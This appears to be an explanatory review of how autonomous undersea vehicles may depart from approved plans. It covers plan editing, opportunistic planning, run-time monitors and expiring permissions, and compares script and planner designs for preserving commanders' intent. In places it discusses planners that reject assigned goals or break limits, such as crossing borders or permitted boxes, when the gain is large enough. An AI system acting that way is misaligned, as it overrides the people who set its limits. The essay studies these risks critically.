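Nobody can check a new plan while the vehicle is out of contact, but operators can limit in advance how far it may depart from the approved plan. They can let the vehicle edit that plan using pieces prepared before launch, or let it plan freely within fixed limits that a separate program enforces.

### Editing a plan with prepared pieces

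Harris and colleagues designed a method for editing an approved plan. Most of the work happens before launch, when an ordinary planner makes the initial plan and the software then marks decision points where the vehicle may change it. The software puts these points after the actions whose resource use is hardest to predict, because the vehicle learns the most by completing them.

For each decision point, the software prepares a plan fragment for every possible goal. A fragment is a short list of actions that would achieve one goal from that point, such as "travel from A to C, then collect the data".

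At sea, the vehicle recalculates its chance of finishing after every action. Suppose these tasks remain:

| Task | Average battery use | Standard deviation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey D | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Survey E | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Trip home | 15 | 4 | – |

If battery use varies independently from task to task, the total has a mean μ of 45 and a standard deviation σ of √(4² + 2² + 4²), or 6. With b units left in the battery, the chance of finishing is

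P = Φ((b − μ) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a bell-shaped distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. With 50 units left, P is about 80%. With the user's threshold at 84.1%, as in Harris and colleagues' tests, this vehicle has to drop a goal at the next decision point.

The software builds one version of the plan without D and another without E. In each, it deletes the actions that served only the missing goal and any round trip that no longer has a purpose. It then discards versions that break a limit or still fall below 84.1%, and scores the others. Leaving memory aside, the score is P² × reward, which gives safety extra weight. The plan without D scores about 2 and the plan without E about 5.95, so the vehicle drops E. If removing one goal is not enough, the software removes more, one at a time. If it has to remove them all, it aborts the mission.

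If growth on the hull raised the battery use of all three tasks together, σ would be 10 and the chance of finishing would be only 69%. The latest battery reading accounts for the energy already used, but the method does not raise its estimates for the remaining tasks.

### Fitting in another survey

If the vehicle has battery to spare, it can add a goal by merging that goal's fragment into the current plan. The merging algorithm works like this:

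1. Take the first action in the fragment and find every point in the current plan where its conditions hold.
2. At each point, check whether inserting the action would undo something that a later action needs.
3. If it would, look for a later action in the fragment that restores what is missing. If there is none, reject that point.
4. Insert the action and repeat with the next one, until the plan achieves both the old goals and the new one.
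5. If nothing works, generate a "stitching plan" that leads from the end of the fragment back to a state the old plan can continue from. Add it to the fragment and try again.

Suppose the current plan goes from A to B, and the fragment goes from A to C. After the survey at C, the stitching plan returns the vehicle to A because the current plan's next action starts there. If travel takes 4 units between A and C, 3 between C and B, and 5 between A and B, the merged plan takes 13 units of travel. Going straight from C to B would reduce the total to 7.

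The vehicle adopts a merged plan only if the plan meets the 84.1% threshold and scores higher than the current one. It also checks whether to add the goal later. In an example from Harris and colleagues, a detour to transmit a dataset takes 100 units from where the vehicle is now, but only 20 from a place it will visit anyway.

In principle, reviewers could read every fragment before launch. With 30 actions, 20 possible goals and a decision point after every fifth action, there would be 120 fragments. But reviewers could not read every combination of the fragments, and they could not read the stitching plans in advance because the vehicle generates those at sea.

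### Results against a fixed plan and OPTIC

Harris and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. Their map had 20 survey locations with one dataset each. Four missions began with either 5 or 10 datasets to collect, and the vehicle could add others along the way. The team ran each mission 50 times at each of three levels of battery and memory, drawing the resource use of each action at random. They used the same draws for the fixed plan and the edited plans.

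Overall, the vehicle completed 95.6% of missions when it could edit its plan and 92.2% when it could not. When resources were scarce, it completed 96.6% with editing and 83.5% without, but editing reduced the average reward by 7.7% because the vehicle gave up goals to finish. When resources were more plentiful, the fixed plan succeeded 96–97% of the time, and editing increased the average reward by 7.9%.

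Memory may explain many of the fixed plan's failures. The lowest battery level covered average use plus one standard deviation for every action, which is generous if the actions vary independently. The lowest memory level covered only the largest expected dataset plus one standard deviation, so that dataset had about an 84% chance of fitting, close to the fixed plan's 83.5% success rate. The simulation is therefore weaker evidence about batteries than it appears. It also did not include a lasting cause of high energy use, such as hull growth.

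Once 20% of actions had a decision point, adding more made no significant difference. This helps reviewers because plans with fewer decision points have fewer fragments to read.

The choice of when to edit the plan mattered more. The common method is based on the difference between past resource use and the prediction, while Harris and colleagues used a test based on the chance of finishing the rest of the plan. Their test earned 10.5% more reward, and when resources were low it succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the common method. The common method removed nearly as many goals as it added, probably because it kept deleting goals and putting them back.

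OPTIC is an established planner for missions with more goals than the vehicle has the resources to complete. It could not solve the original missions, so Harris and colleagues used five smaller ones, each with five compulsory and five optional goals. They removed all uncertainty, prevented their own method from dropping goals, and had each program plan once before departure.

The merged plans achieved an average of 93.2% of OPTIC's reward per unit of battery, so keeping the old plan's structure reduced efficiency by about 7% on these small problems. OPTIC earned 3.26% more reward and used 2.59% less battery, but it found a plan in only 90% of cases, while merging found one every time. The comparison does not measure how well either program adapts, because nothing unexpected happened.

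### Is a similar plan a faithful one?

Harris and colleagues value resemblance because people approve the risks to the vehicle, to others and to the environment before the mission. If the vehicle changes one survey and keeps the rest, most of that assessment still applies. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, in *Plan stability*, gave this property its name. A simple way to measure the difference between an old plan Π and a new plan Π′ is to count the actions that appear in only one of them:

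|Π \ Π′| + |Π′ \ Π|

A small number of changes to a plan can still cause a large loss. Suppose a vehicle has to map a seabed cable in ten survey legs and photograph a suspected break. Each leg uses 3 units of battery, and the photograph uses 12, including the detour. Partway through, the vehicle is 10 units short of what it needs to finish.

| Edit | Actions removed | Battery saved | What the operators get |
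|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the detour and the photograph | 2 | 12 | A full map, but no picture of the break |
| Drop four survey legs | 4 | 12 | Part of the map and the picture |

Dropping the photograph changes fewer actions, but the break may be why the operators sent the vehicle. The editing method scores plans by value instead of resemblance, but it could lead to the same mistake. It looks for a single deletion that lets the plan meet the threshold again, and only deleting the photograph saves enough. The vehicle would drop the photograph even if the operators had valued it at 50 and each leg at 1. They could prevent this by marking the photograph as a goal that the vehicle may not remove, but then the mission's purpose would be protected by their instruction rather than by the resemblance between the plans.

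Other people may also rely on the plan. In *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014) distinguish keeping a new plan similar to the old one from keeping commitments, such as reaching a meeting point on time. They tested both aims, along with replanning from scratch, in a simulated warehouse and found that none was a good substitute for another. One of their measures counts only the old actions that are missing from the new plan. Inserting a two-day survey before a vehicle's pickup would count as no change by that measure, even though the delay might make the vehicle miss its ship.

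Talamadupula and colleagues give three reasons to prefer a new plan that resembles the old one. It is easier to explain to a supervisor, it disrupts fewer people who were relying on the old plan, and it needs less rechecking if the planner's model is incomplete. A submerged vehicle can't explain a change until it regains contact with its supervisor, but the third reason still applies because only the old steps have had any review.

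### Tasks nobody listed before launch

The prepared fragments cover only goals that people thought of in advance. Cashmore, Fox, Long and colleagues worked on opportunistic planning, in which an undersea vehicle fits an unexpected task into spare time and leaves the main plan in place.

Suppose a vehicle must reach a reporting point by 18:00. At 14:00, when it is 90 minutes away, its sonar detects an unknown object. It has two and a half hours to spare, so it can spend an hour inspecting the object and returning to its route if it has enough battery. If the inspection would take three hours, the vehicle records the position and carries on.

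This protects the original tasks better than a method that can replace them with new ones. But inserting tasks can't rescue a plan that now needs too many resources, a criticism Harris and colleagues make of earlier opportunistic plans, which used branches only to add goals. They also argue that requiring a very high chance of success, such as 95%, makes a vehicle miss many opportunities it could have taken safely.

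A full replanner could consider the new task and all the old ones together, and might find a better order. Harris and colleagues did not test opportunistic planning itself, but they compared their own way of inserting and deleting goals with replanning from scratch. The table gives the share of cases in which each method found a plan:

| Change | Editing the plan | Replanning from scratch |
|---|---|---|
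| Add a goal without a stitching plan | 84.6% | 62.1% |
| Add a goal with a stitching plan | 61.5% | 98.2% |
| Remove a goal | 46.2% | 85.2% |

Editing took a more predictable amount of time than replanning, which often reached its two-minute limit. But editing failed in more than half the cases where the vehicle needed to remove a goal, the change that matters most for safety. An operator could let the vehicle replan from scratch whenever an edit fails, but the reviewers would then have to approve the replanner as well.

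### A free planner inside fixed limits

A run-time monitor makes it less important how the vehicle arrived at its plan. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplex architecture, in which a monitor gives control to a trusted controller when it detects a violation. The paper concerns uncrewed aircraft, but the design also suits undersea vehicles. The planner can be complicated and unproven as long as the monitor and the trusted controller are simple enough to check thoroughly.

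To prevent a breach, the monitor has to act before the vehicle reaches the limit. For the edge of a permitted area, it needs a margin of about

v × t + r + e

where v is the vehicle's speed, t is the time it takes to detect the problem and respond, r is the room it needs to turn, and e is the possible error in its position. At 1.5 metres per second, with 10 seconds to respond and 15 metres to turn, the margin is 30 metres plus e.

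In *The OpRegionV24 Behavior*, Benjamin describes a monitor of this kind from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It uses three nested areas, and the vehicle normally works in the innermost one. If the vehicle leaves the middle area, the software steers it back, by default at 1 metre per second. The software orders an all-stop if the vehicle leaves the outer area, exceeds a maximum depth or mission time, or goes below a minimum height above the sea floor. The time limit can also greatly reduce the area that people have to search for a missing vehicle.

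A vehicle at Britain's National Oceanography Centre has a monitor called the Last Response Engine, which enforces operational rules and can start collision avoidance (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020). It sits between the operator's instructions and the autopilot, according to *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), so it can guard against human mistakes as well as software errors. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) reports a computer-checked proof that the model of the engine cannot deadlock, or get stuck with no possible next step. A safety program must have this property, but the proof doesn't show that the engine's limits are the right ones.

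Operators usually set limits on things the vehicle can measure or estimate. *public class OperationalLimits extends IMCMessage*, code from the marine robotics laboratory LSTS in Porto, has fields for area, depth, height above the bottom, speed and vertical speed. MBARI's *Deprecated/Engineering/depthLimit.xml*, an old test mission, also sets a minimum distance from shore of 3 kilometres, a communication interval of 60 minutes and a maximum duration of six hours.

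The strength of the guarantee depends on the measurement behind it:

| Limit | What the monitor needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A clock | The vehicle may be unable to carry out the response |
| Depth | A pressure sensor | A damaged or heavy vehicle may be unable to climb |
| Area | An estimated position | The estimate may have drifted |
| Battery reserve | The charge and an estimate of the energy needed to get home | The trip home may take more energy than expected |

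A monitor can enforce the temporal-logic rules that a model checker tests before launch, but it can't infer the mission's purpose. In the cable example, the vehicle could skip the photograph and return on time, at a safe depth and with plenty of battery, and the monitor would never intervene.

Some monitors also check progress. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) proposes one for robots that repeatedly visit the same areas, to guard against stalls and sensor faults that invalidate the plan's assumptions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a framework that checks whether a simulated car can still complete its mission after its next move. The mission requires the car to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within a budget.

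The cable vehicle's monitor could likewise check, before starting another survey leg, that enough battery remained to photograph the break and get home. The limits would then include part of the mission's purpose, but only because someone had specified that the photograph was essential.

### When a limit ends a sound mission

A monitor that stops the vehicle too readily can cause the mission failure it was meant to prevent. Suppose a vehicle checks its height above the sea floor once a second, and one reading in a million is falsely low, perhaps because of an echo from a fish. Over a 30-day mission, it makes about 2.6 million checks. If a single low reading stops the vehicle, there is a 93% chance that a false alarm will end the mission.

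Requiring three low readings in a row would filter out nearly all isolated errors and delay a genuine response by only two seconds. It would not filter out a shoal of fish that stayed under the vehicle for ten seconds. A longer delay would prevent more false alarms but let the vehicle get closer to the sea floor before responding.

Benjamin added a delay to the area limit because false position fixes were relatively common in earlier years. By default, the vehicle stops only after it has appeared to be outside the outer area for half a second. The published logic has no similar delay for depth or height, so any filtering of those readings has to happen elsewhere.

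The order of the checks can also matter, because the software tests the outer boundary before it tries to steer the vehicle back. In one of Benjamin's sample configurations, the two boundaries are 10 metres apart. If a vehicle surfaced after a long dive and a GPS fix moved its estimated position by 100 metres, the estimate could jump past both boundaries. The vehicle would then stop without trying to return, even if it could easily have resumed its mission.

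An operator can reset the monitor after deciding that it is safe to do so. People on the ship could similarly have overridden DINOS-R during its first dive, but a vehicle alone for a month might wait a long time for such a command. Its operators could let it resume automatically once it had confirmed its position and returned to the permitted area, but they would have to decide beforehand which breaches were harmless enough to allow this.

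Position error can greatly reduce the area a vehicle can use, even when the area limit is correct. A margin of 8 kilometres on every side, enough for the glider that lost its position under the ice, would shrink a permitted area 20 kilometres wide to a usable strip 4 kilometres wide. Keeping the full margin could force a vehicle to abandon most of its survey, but reducing it would weaken the guarantee that the vehicle stays inside the permitted area.

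### What each compromise asks of a reviewer

Operators can combine these methods, for example by adding a monitor to a vehicle that edits its plan. The reviewer then has to check both methods, including whether the monitor might flag a legitimate edit as a fault.

| Compromise | Fixed before launch | Left to the vehicle | What a reviewer must read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing with prepared fragments | The initial plan, fragments, decision points, values and lowest acceptable chance of success | Which goals to drop or add, where to insert them, and any stitching plans | The initial plan and fragments, the values, and which goals depend on each other or must stay |
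| Opportunistic planning | The main plan, the kinds of extra task allowed, and the time and battery to protect | Whether to accept a task, and how to do it | The main plan, the list of allowed tasks, and the rule for calculating what is spare |
| Free planner with a run-time monitor | The goals, domain model, limits and response to a breach | The route, the order of tasks, and which optional goals to drop | The goals and model, every limit and its margin, the response, and evidence that the monitor and sensors work |
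| Free planner with a monitor that also protects essential tasks | All of the above, plus a list of essential tasks and their estimated costs | Everything that keeps the essential tasks achievable | All of the above, plus whether the list captures the purpose and the cost estimates are sound |

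## Which design better preserves human intent?

With any of these compromises, people still have to decide what the vehicle should protect when it can't protect everything. Supporters of scripts and planners disagree about that partly because they emphasise different parts of intent. Naval writers mostly argue about who answers for the vehicle's actions and whether the mission still serves its purpose, while scientists argue about what data the vehicle brings back.

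### A commander's case for fixed orders

The Naval Postgraduate School's designers, who developed the table with three exits per phase, start from responsibility. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Commanders can answer for an outcome only if they were in a position to foresee it.
2. To foresee what a vehicle out of contact will do, they have to understand how its orders lead from each task to the next.
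3. If software changes those orders after approval, their understanding no longer covers what the vehicle does.
4. An approved order must therefore reach execution with its meaning unchanged.

Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, describe a process in which a senior mission specialist tests every branch of the orders, formally approves them, and can then reasonably accept legal accountability for any errors in them.

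The school first tried the alternative in the 1990s, when its vehicle Phoenix used a program that decided what to do by logical inference from goals, rules and facts. Phoenix completed all its missions at sea, and the team never lost it. But the designers later rejected this approach for the top layer of control because they could not test every course of action the program might infer, and an unnoticed contradiction among the rules could have made its behaviour unpredictable.

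Brutzman (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*, sums up the aim as giving commanders confidence that their vehicles "will do what they are told to do" and won't do what they are forbidden to do. This aim covers orders and limits, but omits the third part of intent, purpose. The vehicle therefore preserves the commander's purpose only if the commander turned it into good orders before launch.

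The main objection is to the first premise, because military responsibility usually extends beyond what a commander foresees. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* describes this responsibility as an obligation "for everything a unit does or fails to do", and argues that a commander can delegate control to a machine while keeping command. A ship's captain, for example, may have to answer for a collision that happened while the captain was asleep. The school's designers partly agree, since they hold that someone who deploys a lethal vehicle is liable for its later actions even if they were unforeseen.

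A defender can reply that answering for an event is different from being guilty of it. International criminal law generally holds commanders guilty of their troops' crimes only if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. Commanders who must answer for everything also have more reason to want predictable orders.

This reply works, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A commander who can't foresee the vehicle's route may still foresee that it will stay out of a fishing zone and return by day 30. The school's own design relies on this kind of foresight, since the middle layer chooses the search pattern and the officer approves only what happens when the search ends. Its designers would even allow experimental AI in that layer, because every way a task can end leads to an exit the officer has read. The two sides therefore disagree more about how many decisions a vehicle may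 make between approved points than about whether it may make any.

### A commander's case for replanning

The engineers on Britain's BAUUV programme and the researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory start from the age of the orders:

1. Orders reflect what people knew when they wrote them.
2. Over several weeks, the threats, the vehicle's health or what is known about the sea may change.
3. After some of these changes, carrying out the orders would defeat their purpose.
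4. The vehicle often can't consult anyone in time.
5. It must therefore be able to change its plan, and perhaps its goals.

Woodrow and colleagues add the practical reason that navies are short of people to write and supervise detailed missions. They also want the vehicle to replan when its commander sends new goals. A commander could then send "search this bay as well" during a brief contact and leave the software to fit the search in, whereas a scripted vehicle would need a revised script.

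Researchers at the Naval Research Laboratory have considered software that rejects an assigned goal, for instance because the vehicle's sensors have detected something the operator didn't know about. Most navies would expect a human captain to do the same in some circumstances, such as after discovering that the target is a hospital ship.

However, the planner's goals, values and limits are as old as a script's waypoints. The vehicle can update its estimate of the current, but not its estimate of what the commander wants. If it can also choose goals, a lot depends on how the software ranks them. In one of the laboratory's designs, the score of a possible goal g is

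score(g) = Σ uₘ × fₘ(g)

The sum covers three motives m: achieving the operators' goals, saving resources and visiting new situations. The urgency uₘ measures how pressing a motive is now, and fₘ(g) measures how well a plan for goal g would serve that motive. The urgency of visiting new situations starts high and falls. The urgency of the operators' goals rises the longer the vehicle goes without achieving one.

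Suppose the vehicle can either carry out the survey it was sent to do or visit an unmapped trench, and both use the same resources. With invented figures, the scores might be:

| | Urgency of operators' goals | Urgency of exploring | Score for survey | Score for trench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the mission | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.38 | **0.90** |
| Later | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.94** | 0.20 |

(The survey serves the operators' goals fully and exploration slightly, with values of 1 and 0.2. The trench has values of 0 and 1.)

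The vehicle would visit the trench first, although nobody had ordered it to. The laboratory tested this design only on simulated Mars rovers, where it did about as well as software with hand-written rules for choosing goals. A navy could weight the operators' goals much more heavily, but then it would be relying on the orders again.

Supporters of replanning can reply that goals go out of date more slowly than routes. An order to check a channel for mines by the 20th still makes sense after a storm, a thruster failure or a change in the current, any of which could ruin a list of waypoints. This argument is convincing for physical changes that the vehicle can detect, but much less so for changes in the mission's purpose, which usually happen ashore.

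Even physical changes can go undetected. In one of the laboratory's tests on a real vehicle, low-level software misjudged the vehicle's motion and the vehicle strayed well off course, but the goal-reasoning software received no report of this. The researchers took this as a reason to develop more robust goal selection. It is at least as good a reason to improve fault detection, because goal-selection software cannot respond to unreported faults.

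### A scientist's case for fixed lines

Scientists have three good reasons to fix a survey's lines before launch. Much of a survey's value comes from comparison with other years or places, which is easiest if the vehicle samples them all in the same way. Ship time is expensive, so a scientist may not get another chance if the vehicle changes the plan and fails. Finally, a scientist who wants to report that something is absent has to have looked everywhere. Moline and Benoit-Bird kept to fixed patterns on 49 of their 50 squid missions partly because they wanted comparable data.

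A supporter of adaptation could object that scientists can correct for a vehicle that takes extra readings in interesting places. Suppose a survey area has ten equal squares, with 100 animals in one and none in the others, so the true average is 10 per square. A fixed survey with one reading in each square finds this average. An adaptive vehicle takes the same ten readings and then ten more in the crowded square, so 11 of its 20 readings are 100 and the simple average is 55. If the scientists instead average the readings within each square, and then average the ten squares, they get 10. If individual readings vary, the extra readings also give them a better estimate for the crowded square.

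This correction works only if the vehicle visited all ten squares. If it used so much energy in the crowded square that it skipped four others, the scientists have no data to average for those four and can't tell whether they were empty.

Full coverage is therefore the strongest of the three premises. A vehicle can achieve it and still adapt by completing its fixed lines first, then using any remaining energy for a closer look, as AsterX did off La Ciotat. That works well for a wreck, but a drifting object may be gone by the time the vehicle returns.

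### A scientist's case for following what turns up

Plumes, algal blooms and layers of suspended sediment can move or disappear within days. Planners drawing the route can't know exactly where these features will be, but the vehicle can often detect them when it reaches them. If the mission is to study one, the vehicle should be able to decide where to go next.

Suppose a patch of unusual water 1 kilometre across is somewhere in a box 20 kilometres square. If the vehicle swims parallel lines 5 kilometres apart, the chance that one of them crosses the patch is about 1 in 5. Lines 1 kilometre apart would be almost certain to cross a patch that stayed still, but they would total about 400 kilometres and take 74 hours at 1.5 metres per second. In that time, a patch drifting at 0.1 metres per second would move 27 kilometres, which is more than the width of the box.

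An adaptive vehicle has the same problem, because it has to find the patch before it can follow it. With lines 5 kilometres apart, it too has only a 20% chance of crossing the patch.

But the vehicle may be able to detect diluted traces much further from the patch. If the traces extend over a width of 4 kilometres, the chance of crossing them is 80%. In a quarter of those cases, the line also crosses the patch itself. In the rest, a vehicle on fixed lines would record a faint trace and carry on, while an adaptive one could turn towards the stronger readings.

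A simple rule might be enough to make that turn. The case for a planner is stronger if following the patch competes with other surveys for energy, or if the vehicle also has to meet a ship on time.

### Can a machine take orders as a subordinate does?

Naval supporters of both designs appeal to mission command, the practice of giving subordinates a purpose and limits and letting them choose the method. American commanders train people in it so that units cut off from their superiors can adapt and carry on (NDU Press, 2017). A submerged vehicle is also cut off for most of its mission.

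US Navy officer McGeehan argues in *Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 1* that navies should command autonomous vehicles this way too, and worries that commanders used to constant contact will insist on controlling every detail. Admiral King made a similar complaint in 1941, when he told the Atlantic Fleet that its senior officers were issuing orders on "how as well as what to do" and that their subordinates were losing the habit of initiative.

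But King was writing about officers who shared years of training with their commanders. McGeehan accepts that software may behave unexpectedly and may not respond to a new situation with human judgment. The essay's example is the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms followed their rules regardless of context and briefly wiped about $1 trillion off share values.

Mission command also requires a high level of mutual trust at every level of command, according to Australian doctrine quoted in The Forge's *Autonomous Systems Auftragstaktik and Governance*. The Association of the US Army reports an objection from the security expert Robert Bunker, who writes that machines have no morals or emotions and do not understand honour or self-sacrifice.

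For most undersea missions, the planner's lack of a shared background with its commander is probably a bigger problem than its lack of honour. Suppose the order is "watch the strait until Friday and don't get caught". A human captain would know not to hide beneath a ferry route, and might break off the watch to report a life raft. A planner will account for ferries and life rafts only if somebody has included them in its goals or constraints. The captain can also repeat the plan back before leaving, so the commander can correct any misunderstanding. Running the planner ashore is only a partial substitute, because it covers only the situations people thought to test.

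The Modern War Institute at West Point suggests adapting one part of the commander's intent for machines, the "key tasks" that a force must perform. These would be fairly easy to enter as a planner's goals. But a list of key tasks leaves out their purpose, which a subordinate needs to know when a task becomes impossible or pointless.

The Naval Postgraduate School uses mission command to support structured orders. Its *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* states that vehicles must comply with their commander's intent throughout their deployment. Brutzman and colleagues conclude that a commander can have a mission-command relationship with a vehicle by issuing mission-type orders that it carries out by itself.

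This keeps only part of the practice. The vehicle can choose how to search an area, but people have fixed the order of the tasks and the response to each ending. Under the doctrine that Brutzman and colleagues quote, subordinates should also "exercise initiative", and a table of exits leaves little room for that. Brutzman and colleagues could reply that a vehicle has to earn initiative by qualifying for particular duties, as they propose, just as navies give a new sailor less freedom than a captain.

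The analogy therefore supports stating a purpose and limits, but not relying on the vehicle to fill in what the commander left out. It favours an onboard planner when people can write down nearly everything that matters, which is often realistic for a mapping survey but much less so for a wartime patrol.

The commander may also change during the mission. In October 2026 the US Navy deployed an uncrewed surface vessel with a carrier strike group for the first time. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* asks what happens to such vessels if their controlling ship is lost. A human crew would look for the next officer in the chain of command, but a submerged vehicle would carry on with its last orders, whether it was following a script or replanning onboard.

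### A plume that leads out of the permitted box

Suppose a research vehicle has consent to survey a box 20 kilometres square in another country's waters. It was sent to find the source of a plume, and its orders are to swim a set of lines. On day 6 the readings get stronger towards the edge of the box, which suggests that the source is outside.

| Design | Orders | Purpose | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
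| Script with fixed lines | Kept | Mostly lost, though the map shows where the plume leaves the box | Kept |
| Planner that treats the box as a constraint | Changed, because it drops some lines to study the edge | Partly kept, because the scientists get a better idea of where the source is | Kept |
| Planner that treats leaving the box as a cost | Changed | Kept if it finds the source | Broken |

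The planner that penalizes leaving the box may still send the vehicle outside it for a large enough gain, just as BAUUV's weights let a large enough gain outweigh any risk. If the box reflects another country's consent, the planner's operators should have made its edge a hard constraint.

Brutzman and colleagues (2013) discuss a similar case, in which an enemy submarine escapes by illegally entering a protected marine area. The pursuing vehicle either aborts and goes home or refers the decision to its commander. Aborting the plume survey would be wasteful because the vehicle can still do useful work inside the box.

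Asking for permission is more attractive, but from 1,000 metres the vehicle needs about an hour to surface and return. If the answer takes another two hours, a patch drifting at 0.1 metres per second will have moved about 1.1 kilometres. A vent on the sea floor will not have moved, but a submarine will probably have escaped. The scientists may also be unable to give permission, since only the coastal state can extend its consent. The planner that treats the box as a constraint is the best of the three designs here, and the scientists can apply to follow the plume on a later expedition.

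### A damaged vehicle near foreign waters

Suppose a naval vehicle has damaged a thruster and has enough energy to travel 80 nautical miles. Its orders are to return by a route around a headland, which is 100 nautical miles long. Their purpose is to bring back the vehicle and its data, and one of the limits is to stay out of foreign waters. A shortcut of 60 nautical miles would take it through a neighbouring country's territorial sea.

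A script follows the ordered route and respects the border until the vehicle runs out of energy 20 miles short of home. The mission's purpose is then lost unless a friendly ship reaches the vehicle first. A planner that treats the border as a constraint finds no way home. If its domain model includes an action such as "wait for recovery", it can choose a good place to wait and get the vehicle there with energy to spare for its beacon. This plan respects the border and has a better chance of saving the data, but it abandons the ordered route. Without such an action, the planner has no valid plan and the vehicle has to fall back on a fixed abort.

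A planner that only penalizes crossing the border may take the shortcut. The vehicle would then achieve the mission's purpose but break its limit. If it crossed submerged, it would also break the rule that foreign underwater vehicles must travel on the surface there. Crossing on the surface would give away the vehicle's position and might be lawful, although it is unsettled whether an uncrewed vehicle has the same right of passage as a ship.

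The best result depends on why the commander set the limit. If the aim was to avoid a diplomatic crisis, losing the vehicle is probably better than crossing the border. If the commander was worried only about poor charts, a careful crossing might be acceptable. A human captain would probably know the reason. With an onboard planner, the commander would have to specify which limits the vehicle must never break and which it may break to avoid being lost.

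The neighbouring country would also have to work out whether the crossing was deliberate. CIMSEC, the Center for International Maritime Security, notes that the more autonomously a vessel operates, the harder it is to tell whether people intended a particular action. If a scripted vehicle followed a planned route through foreign waters, somebody probably chose that route, but a route chosen by an onboard planner might reflect a deliberate decision, a default setting or an error. A government could therefore order an intrusion and blame the software.

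### A ceasefire declared after launch

Suppose a vehicle has orders to lay mines outside an enemy port on day 20. On day 12 the two countries agree to a ceasefire, but the vehicle is out of contact.

Both designs would lay the mines even if a ceasefire had removed the reason for laying them. The vehicle might respect every limit in its software and still break the most important one, that it must not attack during a ceasefire. Even if the software included that limit, the vehicle could not detect a ceasefire with sonar or depth sensors. A planner could make matters worse. If a patrol blocked the approach to the port, a script might fail, while a planner might find another route and lay the mines anyway.

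Human judgment and shared training do not solve this problem either. On 4 May 1945 the German navy ordered its submarines to stop attacking. The next day, U-853 sank the American cargo ship *Black Point* off Rhode Island. American ships then sank the submarine, killing everyone aboard, so nobody knows whether the crew had received the order.

The most useful safeguard is to make permission expire unless it is renewed. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives" to keep commanders morally and legally responsible for autonomous weapons. Such a directive could allow the vehicle to lay mines only if it had recently received a renewal. A vehicle with a suitable aerial could receive one at a depth of 10 to 20 metres, without surfacing or transmitting.

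Requiring a renewal before the vehicle lays mines is safer than relying on a recall order, because a lost message then prevents the minelaying instead of letting it go ahead. The vehicle stays within its limit but may fail to carry out orders that still stand. The requirement works equally well as a trigger in a script or a constraint on a planner.

The commander still has to choose how long each renewal lasts. Suppose the shore station sends one every day until there is a ceasefire, and the vehicle has a 90% chance of receiving each one:

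| Renewal lasts | Chance of having no valid permission during a war | Longest time the vehicle could still act after a ceasefire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10% | 1 day |
| 3 days | 0.1% | 3 days |
| 7 days | 0.00001% | 7 days |

The middle column assumes that each message succeeds or fails independently. A broken aerial or enemy jamming could block them all, and the vehicle would then do nothing while the war continued. A commander who expects jamming will want longer renewals, which would leave more time for the vehicle to attack after a ceasefire.

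The enemy can't easily check which arrangement the vehicle uses. CIMSEC notes that a government might pretend it can't recall a vessel to gain leverage in negotiations, while secretly keeping a way to stop it. If the enemy believed this about the minelayer, it would have good reason to hunt for the vehicle during the ceasefire, even if the vehicle's permission to lay mines had already expired.
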